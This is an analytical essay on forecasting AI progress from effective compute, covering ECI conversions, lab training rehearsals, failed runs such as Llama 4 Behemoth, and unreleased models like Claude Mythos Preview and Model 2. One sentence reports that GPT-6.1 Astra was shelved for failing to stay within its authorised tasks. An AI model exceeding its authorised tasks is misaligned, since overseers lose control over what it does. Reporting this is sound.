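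In the example of twenty advances, a multiplier of 6.7x would add about 10 points at the middle rate. Measurement error alone gives a 95% range of 5.2x to 8.8x, or roughly 9 to 11 points. The conversion to points adds more uncertainty than measurement error does. Even if a company knew the multiplier was exactly 6.7x, the predicted gain would range from 7 to 12 points, depending on which Llama family sets the rate.

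The real range is probably wider. Epoch AI's interval for the smallest Llama 2 model alone spans 16 points. All the models in the table score below 130, so the conversion may not apply to current models that score above 160. The conversion also comes from model families whose members differ mainly in pretraining compute, whereas much of the recent progress has come from RL.

### Tenfold effective compute in human terms

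An ECI score doesn't measure how a model compares with a professional. Redwood Research speculatively estimates what more effective compute would add to AI systems that already match top experts. With ten times as much, a company could run about three times as many copies of its system, each 1.25 times as fast, and also raise each copy's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations, measured across the people in a profession. One standard deviation is the distance from the median to about the 84th percentile.

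Part of the evidence is the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Redwood Research guesses that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and estimates from exam results that GPT-4 was about one standard deviation better. The improvement varied widely by exam. It was 1.2 standard deviations on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, but only 0.5 on the SAT, the college entrance test. OpenAI reported a rise from about the 10th to the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, which is nearly 2.6 standard deviations. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, the text-only version of GPT-4 scored the same as GPT-3.5.

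The average is similar for OpenAI's reasoning models. On competitive programming problems, o1 was about one standard deviation better than its preview version, and o3 was about one better than o1. OpenAI has said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Redwood Research also considers AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, and estimates that it improved by two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. An average near one standard deviation is plausible for exams and contests, but it is a poor guide to any particular skill. Research may differ especially, because it has no answer key.

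### Success on real research tasks

METR's time horizon is meant to measure ability at longer work. It is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, 2026) reports a rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points doubles the horizon at 80% success. Under that rule and the conversion above, ten times the effective compute would make this horizon three to eight times as long.

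Naam, a technology writer, argues that forecasts of this kind greatly overstate what AI can do in actual research. He relies on data that OpenAI and Google published in autumn 2026 about the tasks their own staff give to AI systems. At an 80% success rate, the tasks were about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure above the one the company reported to account for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from ECI were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as these figures.

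A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or about 25 ECI points by the rule of thumb. A model would need to gain that many points to do in real research what its present score suggests it can do, and the best models have taken nearly two years to gain that many. The objection is therefore serious for anyone who uses a compute forecast to predict when AI will do a researcher's job.

The best reply, which Naam himself mentions, is that the companies may define human time differently from METR. METR times programmers who are generally skilled but may be new to the particular problem. An expert who works on that problem every day can be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, this difference could explain up to a factor of ten of the gap. A full factor of ten would leave a gap of three or four times, or about two doublings. Naam accepts that such a difference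 exists but points out that the total gap is much larger than a factor of ten.

Benchmark tasks also differ in kind from research tasks. They need a clear result that a program can check, while research tasks are often ambiguous and depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. This supports Naam's view that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to the length of research task an AI system can handle today. Benchmark horizons can still be useful for forecasting, because they would grow at the same rate as research horizons if the ratio between the two stayed constant.

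Naam's more important claim is that the ratio is growing. He reports that between June and October, OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicted. His data cover a few months at one company, which revised its method in November. Researchers may also have given newer models harder tasks as they came to trust them, which would hold down the measured success rate even if the models were improving quickly. OpenAI could test this by giving each new model the same set of past research tasks.

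## How laboratories combine advances, and how their forecasts have fared

No frontier company has published its full procedure for combining tested advances into one recipe. The most detailed public account is a recorded conversation about GPT-4.5 that OpenAI released in April 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, questions three people who built the model: Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pretraining; Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect; and a researcher who works on data efficiency. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarises the conversation in machine-generated notes, and Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes longer passages from it.

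### Adding changes in order

OpenAI built up the recipe step by step, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *Behind GPT-4.5*. The team started from a configuration it trusted, GPT-4's, added new elements one at a time, and checked that each gain lasted as the runs grew. Hamamoto wrote the article with AI assistance for a consulting company's website, so it is weak evidence for the details. But Deciphr AI's notes also mention careful sequencing, and scaling studies meant to show whether each benefit would persist. In outline, the process is:

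1. Freeze a trusted recipe, usually that of the last successful model.
2. Add one change and train the new recipe at several sizes.
3. Keep the change if its gain holds up, and drop it if the gain fades.
4. Train the complete recipe in larger and larger rehearsals, and use them to forecast the loss of the final run.
5. Launch the final run and compare its loss with the forecast.

Testing ten advances this way takes 11 recipes at each size, while testing every possible subset would take 1,024. The team also doesn't have to assume that separately measured gains multiply, because it measures each change on top of the earlier ones. In the earlier example of advances A and B, multiplying the gains from the two steps gives the true joint gain of 1.45x, whichever advance is added first.

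The order in which a team tests advances can still affect which ones it keeps. Suppose a normalization technique's only benefit is to keep training stable at a higher learning rate. If the team tests the technique first, it finds no gain and drops it, and then drops the higher learning rate because training becomes unstable. The team finds the gain only if someone suspects the connection and tests the two together.

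### OpenAI's rehearsals for GPT-4.5

The project began about two years before the conversation, when OpenAI knew that it would soon have a large new cluster of chips. The goal was a model "10 times smarter" than GPT-4, in the words of Deciphr AI's notes. This seems to have meant roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute rather than in intelligence. By OpenAI's convention, each whole number in a GPT model's name stands for a hundredfold increase, so half a number stands for a tenfold one. When Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the name to Kantrowitz (2025) in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, he counted efficiency improvements as well as compute.

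Work on the project started a year before the training run and included what one team member called "very large de-risking runs", which tested the hardware as well as the training recipe. A new architecture may lower the loss in a small test but run so slowly when thousands of chips have to exchange data that training takes longer overall. The machine-learning and systems teams therefore started designing the model and its infrastructure together six to nine months before the launch. Hamamoto reports that a large test run at that stage checked whether the model and infrastructure worked together.

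OpenAI judged the rehearsals mainly by loss on text that the model had never seen. It used its internal code, as it had for GPT-4's published forecast, because outsiders have no access to that code, so it should not appear in training data collected from the web. The researcher on data efficiency explained that if the test text resembles the training text, a change that only helps the model memorize will seem to make it more intelligent.

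### What went wrong during the run

OpenAI launched the GPT-4.5 training run with problems still unresolved, because waiting for a perfect setup would have delayed the project too long. The team described this as normal. The model needed more chips than any one of the company's clusters could provide, so OpenAI had to spread the training over several, and the new hardware failed often early in the run. Tootoonchian recalled that the estimated time to completion was at first something like two years. The estimate fell as the team fixed problems, and one group of fixes made training much faster.

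One fault in an OpenAI training run survived for a long time because it was so rare. The run crashed once every hundred or every thousand steps, and the team saw several other symptoms that seemed unrelated. When team members voted on the likely cause, the correct explanation got the fewest votes. The cause was an error in the function that adds up a list of numbers in PyTorch, a widely used software library. OpenAI had written its own code for most heavy calculations and used PyTorch's version only in a few minor places. Correcting one line removed all the symptoms. A short rehearsal could easily have missed such a rare fault.

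Even after a year of rehearsals, OpenAI also lacked accurate forecasts for some parts of the recipe. According to Deciphr AI, one of the team's bigger surprises during training was how various components scaled. Some changes the team made mid-run helped more than it had expected.

The team watched the loss throughout the run. One member said that when the run looked very bad, it turned out to be fine probably about half the time. A departure from the expected loss curve is therefore a reason to investigate, but on its own it is poor evidence that a combination of advances has failed.

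### Whether GPT-4.5 met its forecast

On 27 February 2025, the day GPT-4.5 was released, Chen told Kantrowitz, "We make projections based on all the models we've trained before", and said that GPT-4.5 matched the projection for the next order of magnitude. He denied that the returns from scaling had begun to shrink.

Outsiders cannot check this. For GPT-4, OpenAI had published a graph of the predicted and actual loss, but Chen gave no figure for either. He was also speaking after the result, to a journalist who had asked whether OpenAI had hit a "scaling wall", and the company had a large commercial interest in the answer. His statement is believable because OpenAI had succeeded with the same method before, but it is much weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance.

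Chen also confirmed that OpenAI often stops its large runs, analyses them and restarts them, and said that it had done so with GPT-4 and the reasoning models. If a team corrects the run whenever the loss rises above the predicted curve, the final loss will tend to match the prediction even if some of the original multipliers were wrong. Such a match shows that the company can reach a planned loss with enough work, which matters for predicting its next model, but not that it knew in advance how much each advance would contribute.

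The measure may have been faulty for part of the project. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports in *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) that OpenAI's internal code contained passages copied from public sources. By its account, which does not name a source, experiments had suggested that the model was getting better at generalizing, but the team realised partway through the run that it was reciting code it had memorized. In the April conversation, a member of OpenAI's team still described the internal code as the company's best held-out text, which would make sense if OpenAI had removed the copied passages by then. If the account is right, the copied code is an example of a shared error, because it would have made every change that helped the model memorize look better than it was.

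Even an accurate forecast of GPT-4.5's loss would not have predicted how people received the model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI at first wrote in its technical paper that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", then deleted the line within hours. The model cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, and OpenAI had not decided whether to keep offering it to developers. According to Chen, people in the company's own comparisons preferred it to GPT-4o about 60% of the time for everyday use and nearly 70% for professional work. Lockwood considers it a model that nobody cared about, but the team said in April that users had liked it much more than the team expected. By then reasoning models were outperforming it on difficult problems at a lower price, and a forecast of pretraining loss does not account for such competition.

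### Forecasts that Marin recorded in advance

Better evidence comes from Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its models, code, data and experiments. Its log, *Selected Experiment Reports*, lists tests of single changes and what the team concluded from each. In one test, adding z-loss, a small penalty on the model's output scores, kept those scores from exploding late in training. Few commercial developers publish anything comparable.

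Marin's Delphi project tested whether smaller training runs could predict the loss of a much larger one. The team fixed a rule for setting model size and other training settings from the compute budget, then trained models from 3 × 10^18 FLOP upwards and fitted a scaling law to the smaller ones. It published its forecast before training the largest model, which had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, using 10^23 FLOP. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss, although it used 300 times less compute than the run it predicted.

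An error of 0.2% is very small for a forecast of loss, but it means a much larger error in compute. On the invented curve used earlier, with E at 1.9 and b at 0.1, a run of 10^23 FLOP ends at a loss of 2.30. An error of 0.2% is about 0.0046, or 1.2% of the reducible loss, which corresponds to about 12% of the compute. A forecast this accurate would easily distinguish a recipe worth 4x from one worth 6x, but its error is about as large as the entire gain from one 1.1x advance.

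In spring 2026 Marin did the same with a mixture-of-experts model that had 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Before launching the run, again at 10^23 FLOP, the team published a predicted loss of 2.252 (Liang (2026), *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). About a month later, Percy Liang of Stanford University, who helps lead Marin, announced that the run had reached a lower loss than predicted. A lower loss means a better model, but the difference is still a forecasting error. With the same invented values for E and b, a loss only 0.01 below 2.252 would be equivalent to using about a third more compute.

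Both results support the view that a developer can forecast a complete recipe over a few-hundredfold increase in compute. The usual kind of selective publication can't explain them, because anyone could have seen a miss. However, Delphi, like OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, tested a complete recipe and not a list of separate multipliers.

The forecasts also depend on having fairly large test runs. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, by ahmeda14960, is an interactive graph that forecasts the results of 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP runs of midtraining, a stage late in pretraining that uses more specialised data. The predictions get worse when readers remove the largest test run, and the fit collapses as they remove more. A company that skipped its largest test runs to save money would lose accuracy in the same way.

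### Changing the recipe during training

Marin's earlier models followed a very different approach, which the team calls the "Tootsie Roll" process. As Marin explains in its retrospective, the team began training its 8-billion-parameter model without fully knowing the best recipe and improved the recipe along the way. This avoids a long wait for every experiment to finish, and the finished model was about as good as Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size. But nobody can forecast the final loss from a scaling law, because the recipe changes during the run.

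The team then applied the 8B recipe, with changes, to a model with 32 billion parameters. Most of the recipe transferred, but sudden jumps in the loss, known as spikes, appeared early on. The team decided to tolerate them for two reasons, according to Marin's report on the problem. The model recovered quickly each time, and other developers had said that spikes with quick recoveries were harmless. The model was also far ahead of Marin's earlier test models for the same compute, though the team acknowledged that this comparison was imperfect because the new model used different data and much larger batches, about 32 million tokens per step.

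Marin's 32B training run became seriously unstable between steps 70,000 and 80,000, when the model had already processed more than two trillion tokens, over a third of its eventual 6.4 trillion. According to Marin's retrospective on the run, the team tried limiting the size of updates and skipping unusual batches, but solved the problem only by changing the architecture to normalize the queries and keys in attention. This is the usual remedy for growing attention scores, which Moonshot AI encountered in Kimi K2.

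The loss, which was well ahead of its reference curve, had therefore not predicted the failure. The 8B model had used much the same architecture without trouble, so a forecast based on it would have missed the failure too. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the team also found contaminated data in the last stage of training. One researcher kept the run going all summer, mostly while working on other projects, so a large company with a dedicated team might have caught these problems sooner. OpenAI had such a team for GPT-4.5 but still found its bug during the run.

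### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's Behemoth may be the clearest public case of a large run that failed because its parts did not fit together, but most of the evidence comes from people outside the project. Meta announced the Llama 4 family in April 2025. According to Wolfe's *Llama 4*, it released two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed the much larger Behemoth, which had 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active for each token. Meta claimed that Behemoth already outperformed GPT-4.5, but never released the model.

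Llama 4 was the first Llama generation to use mixture of experts, and its Scout model also had a new arrangement of attention layers for very long texts, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a compilation of what Meta disclosed. Interconnects' *Llama 4* points out that such changes were new to Llama but not to the industry, so Meta was combining ideas that other companies had already used successfully in their own recipes rather than gambling on untested ones.

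Meta had to get most of the advance from those changes. Lockwood's *Llama 4* reports more than 30 trillion tokens of training data. With 288 billion active parameters, that comes to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only 1.4 times as much as the largest Llama 3 model used. Patel and colleagues believe that Meta used three to four times as many tokens as for Llama 3, which would make the compute ratio 2.0 to 2.7. Either increase in compute alone would have produced a modest improvement.

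Patel and colleagues, writing in July 2025, blame four things for the failure:

- **Attention.** Behemoth divided long texts into blocks, and in most layers a token could use only earlier tokens from its own block. This saves memory, but a model that reasons at length loses track of earlier steps when its reasoning crosses into a new block.
- **Routing.** Meta first let each expert choose which tokens to process, which spreads the work evenly during training. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, so the experts have almost nothing to choose from. Meta switched to letting tokens choose their experts partway through, and the result was worse than if it had trained that way from the start.
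- **Data.** Meta also switched in the middle of the run from public web data to text from its own crawler, and had trouble cleaning it and removing duplicates at that scale.
- **Testing.** Some architectural choices went into the model without proper ablations, and nobody had the authority to decide between competing research directions.

The attention problem would have been hard to find with a scaling law. Most of the information needed to predict the next token lies in the text just before it, so a model that can't use text from far back may still have an almost normal average loss. Patel and colleagues believe Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have exposed the weakness. If they are right, more runs on the ladder would have helped only if Meta had also measured something other than loss.

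This account is plausible and technically specific, but Patel and colleagues present it as their belief, and Meta has not confirmed it. The delay is even less well documented. *Meta delays the launch of llama 4 behemoth*, by the consultancy Okoone, attributes it to doubts inside Meta about whether the improvement justified a release. Those doubts could have come from Meta combining the advances badly, or from a model that met its targets but looked poor beside newer competitors. Interconnects already considered Behemoth weaker than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in April.

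A loss predicted before the run would help to separate these explanations. Meta published its forecast for Llama 3, which succeeded, but nothing comparable for Behemoth. Companies are generally more likely to publish successes than failures, so the record of accurate forecasts from GPT-4, Llama 3 and GPT-4.5 almost certainly makes forecasting look more reliable than it is.

### What research leaders have said about their next models

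Leaders of AI companies often say they can see further improvements coming. Some have access to unfinished work that few others see, but they also want to attract investors and respond to competitors. Few of their statements are specific enough to check.

Chen made a forecast that can be partly checked. In the interview of February 2025, Kantrowitz asked whether GPT-5 would struggle to meet high expectations. Chen answered "I don't think so", because OpenAI could now scale models through both pretraining and reasoning, and said that GPT-5 could be "the combination of a lot of these things coming together". OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Chen was right that it would combine pretraining with reasoning, though that was largely his company's own decision. He gave no hint in the interview that GPT-5 would use less training compute than GPT-4.5, and he did not predict a score that could be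 used to judge whether it met expectations.

In April 2025, the OpenAI data efficiency researcher made a longer-term forecast. He expected the field to start "stacking data efficiency wins", with 10% from one advance and 20% from another, as it had long done with compute. He thought it foolish to predict that progress would hit a wall without a reason to expect one. His forecast included advances that had not yet been combined or even found, but he gave no date or total. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, similarly argued in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that a new technique opens up an "overhang" of improvements for researchers to work through. This is a good reason to expect rapid progress soon after a breakthrough such as reasoning, but it doesn't establish how large the overhang is or when it will run out.

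In April 2026, shortly after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported how OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an unreleased base model codenamed Spud. He said it was "a new pre-train" that would be better both "qualitatively" and "quantitatively" and able to solve "much harder problems". Brockman probably based this on test results or fitted curves, but he gave no benchmark, score or margin, so almost any stronger successor would have made the prediction come true.

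## What public evidence shows about unreleased models

Brockman gave no figures for Spud, but companies have given dates and test scores for a few other unreleased models. The dates and scores allow a rough estimate of how far ahead those models were.

### Three parts of the gap

The gap between what a company has and what the public can use has three parts. The release delay is the time between a model's completion and its release. The capability gap is the difference in performance between the company's best unreleased model and its best released one. The uncombined gain is the further improvement the company expects from methods that no fully trained model uses yet.

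A long delay does not always mean a large capability gap. A company may hold back a slightly better model for half a year, or a much better one for two weeks. Multiplying the delay by the rate of progress gives the average gap in points. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, a six-month delay corresponds to about 7 points, but single models can be far from this average.

Tests of existing models cannot measure the uncombined gain, because no model has yet been trained with all the new methods. Suppose a company's research makes training four times as efficient each year, and the company chose the training methods for its newest model six months ago. If the gains hold at full scale, the methods found since then make training twice as efficient. At 12 ECI points per tenfold increase in effective compute, the middle of the estimates from the Llama models, they would add 3.6 points to the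 score of a new model trained with the same compute. An evaluator could not detect this gain by testing every model the company owns, and the company itself can only forecast it.

### Six dated cases

The table lists six models that were better in at least some respect than anything their developer had released. The dates for GPT-4 come from OpenAI's technical report and release announcement, and those for the Anthropic models come mostly from Anthropic's documents. OpenAI announced the results of both mathematics models. The account of GPT-6.1 Astra's shelving comes from press reports, including one by Reuters in September 2026.

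| Model | First known date inside the company | Release | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | March 2023 | About 13 ECI points over GPT-3.5 |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025, results announced | None planned for several months | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, first internal use | 7 April 2026, selected partners only | About 6 ECI points over Opus 4.6, by an outside estimate |
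| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | None planned | About 1.5 AECI points over Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model of 2026 | September 2026, first result announced | Still unreleased on 6 October 2026 | 722 mathematical manuscripts |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026, internal tests | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | Unknown |

GPT-4 had the longest delay between completion and release, about seven months. Its 13-point gap is approximate because the calculation uses the score of a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and because OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 between August 2022 and March 2023. At today's pace, a 13-point gain would take about 11 months.

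The two mathematics models show how far ahead a company can be in one field, but neither result is enough to estimate a lead in general capability. OpenAI called the olympiad model experimental, and GPT-5, released a few weeks later, was a different model. GPT-6.1 Astra adds little to such an estimate because OpenAI reportedly shelved it for failing to stay reliably within its authorised tasks, which does not show how capable it was.

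These six cases are a biased sample, because companies mostly disclose an unreleased model when it has done something impressive or raised a safety concern. The typical unreleased model is probably less far ahead than these were. A company might also have a model that it has not disclosed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before allowing wide internal use, to make sure the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026.

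Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations that maintain important software access to the model for cybersecurity work only. It did not release the model to the public, and said that its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required this decision.

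Anthropic used the AECI to compare Mythos Preview with its predecessors. The AECI uses the same method as Epoch AI's index but includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The straight line through Anthropic's eight best models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, a level the line would have reached about five months later.

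Anthropic also fitted a line with one bend to the scores, trying the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope after the bend was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. This wide range reflects how little data there is. If the bend is at the last model before Mythos Preview, the later slope depends entirely on one new score, which is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty.

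The jump looks smaller on the public scale. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an outside conversion that puts Mythos Preview at about 161 on the ECI, though this may be slightly too high. That is 6 points above Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, but only about 2.5 above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which had been out since March. On 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. Anthropic was therefore well ahead of its own released models, but its lead over the industry was small and may have lasted only weeks.

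Announcement dates also do not show how long the research behind a model took. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6, but its staff had an early version only 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6. Nobody could have developed and trained the new model in that time, so work on the two must have overlapped. It is therefore misleading to describe the jump between them as half a year of progress in two months.

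Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, came out on 16 April. The company placed it 1.0 point above the trend through Opus 4.6, within the usual error. The release came too soon to support some readers' conclusion that Mythos Preview had not accelerated Anthropic's research. Staff had had even an early version of Mythos Preview for only seven weeks, and much of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably complete before they got it.

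### What caused the jump

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without much help from the AI models of the time. It calls this its most direct evidence and the hardest to support publicly, because the details would help competitors, though it gave external reviewers some additional detail.

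Its other arguments are easier to check. Only older, weaker models could have helped build Mythos Preview, so the jump cannot show what Mythos Preview itself contributes to research. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculates that even this would less than double the rate of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself turned out to be exaggerated. In some cases, it had carried out an approach that a person had specified.

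Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion. Its safety rules set a threshold at which AI compresses two years of progress into one, and a jump caused by AI would have brought the company closer to that threshold. But outside estimates of AI's contribution are lower than Anthropic's. Todd reports an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which Todd thinks would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. That speed-up is too small to explain the jump.

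Todd thinks two other explanations are more likely. The result may have been a fluke, partly because Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may just have caught up, or Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times as large. If training compute also rose fivefold, the middle conversion from the Llama models would predict a gain of about 8 ECI points, more than the estimated 6. The conversion is rough, and price is weak evidence of training compute. But a larger training run would explain why the smaller Opus 4.7 stayed near the old trend, and it is compatible with Anthropic's claim that people made the research advances.

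Before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, the research advance behind it was part of the uncombined gain, and an outsider could not have detected it by testing every Claude model. After training, the advance became part of the capability gap. Anthropic first offered the public a comparable model on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5, three and a half months after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. By then, OpenAI's comparable model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had been available for nearly seven weeks.

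### Model 2

Anthropic disclosed another unreleased model, Model 2, in a risk report on 14 August 2026. According to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026), the company found it noticeably better than Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Staff used both Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, for generating data, and for tasks that the models carry out with little supervision. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2.

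The size of the improvement depends on the measure. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI. At 13.6 points a year, that is just over a month of progress. But on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

thezvi guesses that the AECI understates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work and did not give it as many general skills. This is possible, and in that case the internal lead would be larger in AI research than in general use. But the substitution test may not track general progress closely, since Mythos 5 scored lower on it than the older Mythos Preview. The AECI score may also be less precise than usual. The Spanish technology site Xataka reports that Anthropic did not run its full set of tests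 on Model 2, because it did not intend to release the model, and fewer tests mean wider error bars.

Xataka also claims that Anthropic considered Model 2 too powerful to release. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions it never means to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. This second account deserves more weight because it comes directly from the company, although Anthropic would also have reasons not to advertise a dangerous model. Those 1.5 points are the only part of Model 2's advantage that outsiders can express in general terms.

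### How a changing delay distorts the public trend

Outsiders usually estimate the pace of AI progress from the scores and release dates of public models. This works if the delay between developing a model and releasing it stays the same. If the delay changes, public models can improve faster or slower than the models inside the company.

Let F(t) be the capability of the best model inside the company at time t, and d(t) the release delay. The best released model then has the capability

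R(t) = F(t − d(t))

and its rate of improvement is

R′(t) = F′(t − d)·(1 − d′)

F′ is the internal rate of progress and d′ is the rate at which the delay grows. If the delay is constant, d′ is zero and the public trend has the same slope as the internal one but lags behind it. If the delay grows by three months a year, d′ is 3/12, or 0.25, and the public trend rises at three quarters of the internal rate.

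The same public trend is therefore compatible with several internal ones. For a released trend of 14 ECI points a year, the formula gives:

| Change in delay per year | Internal progress per year |
|---|---|
| Shrinks by 3 months | 11.2 points |
| No change | 14 points |
| Grows by 3 months | 18.7 points |
| Grows by 6 months | 28 points |

The formula also uses the internal pace at an earlier time, t − d, so if a company's research suddenly doubled in speed, its releases would not start improving faster until the delay had passed. With a constant delay of six months and a pace that rose from 14 to 28 points a year, the capability gap would grow from 7 to 14 points during those six months, while the public trend continued as before.

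A shrinking release delay can make public progress look faster than internal progress only for a limited time, because the delay can't fall below zero. A company with a six-month delay could shorten it by three months a year for two years. It could also release its best internal model immediately, for a one-time gain of about 7 points.

In the formula, it is more useful to define the delay d(t) as the time since the company's internal models first reached the level of its best released model. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, so that model's own release delay has no final value. On 8 June 2026, Anthropic's best generally available model was Opus 4.8, with an ECI of 157.7. If the first version of Mythos Preview was already close to its estimated score of 161, Anthropic had passed Opus 4.8's level at least three and a half months earlier, even if Opus 4.8 itself was held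 for only a few weeks before release. On 9 June, Fable 5 raised Anthropic's best public score by 4.8 points, about four months of progress at the usual rate. Someone watching only the releases would have seen slow progress in spring and a large jump in June.

### Models that change before release

The formula assumes that companies release their models unchanged. But a company may make a cheaper version of a model, block some of its abilities, or continue training it after staff begin to use it. Anthropic's staff had only an early version of Mythos Preview in February, and most of the published tests used a later one.

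Safeguards can block some of a model's abilities in its public version. Anthropic, for example, released the same underlying model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that prevented it from helping with risky tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards removed and went only to a small number of trusted partners. The two might perform alike on a mathematics test, but Fable 5 would look much weaker on a hacking test.

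A correction g(t) can be added to the formula for the difference between the model as completed and as released:

R(t) = F(t − d(t)) + g(t)

The correction is positive if the company improves the model before release and negative if it restricts or shrinks the model. A constant correction moves the public trend up or down without changing its slope. If safeguards remove a little more ability every year, however, the public trend will rise more slowly than the internal one, even when the delay before release is constant. The correction also differs between skills, so a general index such as the ECI may show no loss even when the public version of a model refuses most cybersecurity work.

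### Outside estimates

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines the public trend using four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked how well they predicted later releases. It repeated the analysis with the data arranged in four ways so that more frequent releases would not be mistaken for faster progress.

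Progress accelerated on three of the four measures. Overall, the data fit best with separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models. The lack of acceleration may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, so progress in other skills may not have accelerated as much.

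Most of this acceleration must have happened inside the companies too, because shorter release delays can't account for it. On the ECI, Epoch AI found that models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, compared with the frontier's 14. If internal progress had continued at 6 points a year, a public trend of 14 would have required the delay to shrink by 16 months every year, or about 28 months between September 2024 and June 2026. Even GPT-4's delay was only about seven months. The data don't rule out a smaller distortion, such as an internal pace of 12 or 18 points a year instead of 14.

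Another approach is to estimate how much of a company's advantage comes from methods that others do not have. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's training compute, release period and developer to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and treated whatever these factors did not explain as specific to the model.

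By one estimate, training compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Methods shared by the whole field made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period studied. GPT-4.5, the best model in the last part of the data, scored 2.5 higher in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) than Llama 2 70B, the best in the first part. Compute contributed +2.9 to this gap, shared methods +0.7 and the difference between the two companies +0.3. The part specific to each model contributed −1.3, meaning GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than expected.

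The estimated advantage is very uncertain for the companies with the most important unreleased models. The regression implies that OpenAI used compute about 10 times as efficiently as small developers, and Anthropic about 9 times, but neither advantage is statistically distinguishable from zero. The figure for GPT-4.5's compute is also a guess by outsiders. If the true amount were a tenth as large, about 0.8 of the 2.9 would be due to efficiency instead of compute. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such guesses and still found that compute mattered most at the frontier.

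The study can't measure an internal lead, because it includes only released models. It also leaves out reasoning models, which have produced the fastest progress since. But it suggests that an outsider estimating an unreleased model's capability should first find out how much compute went into it. Even that would leave a lot of uncertainty. Among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. With equal compute, this is roughly the difference between scoring 65% and 35% on the exam.

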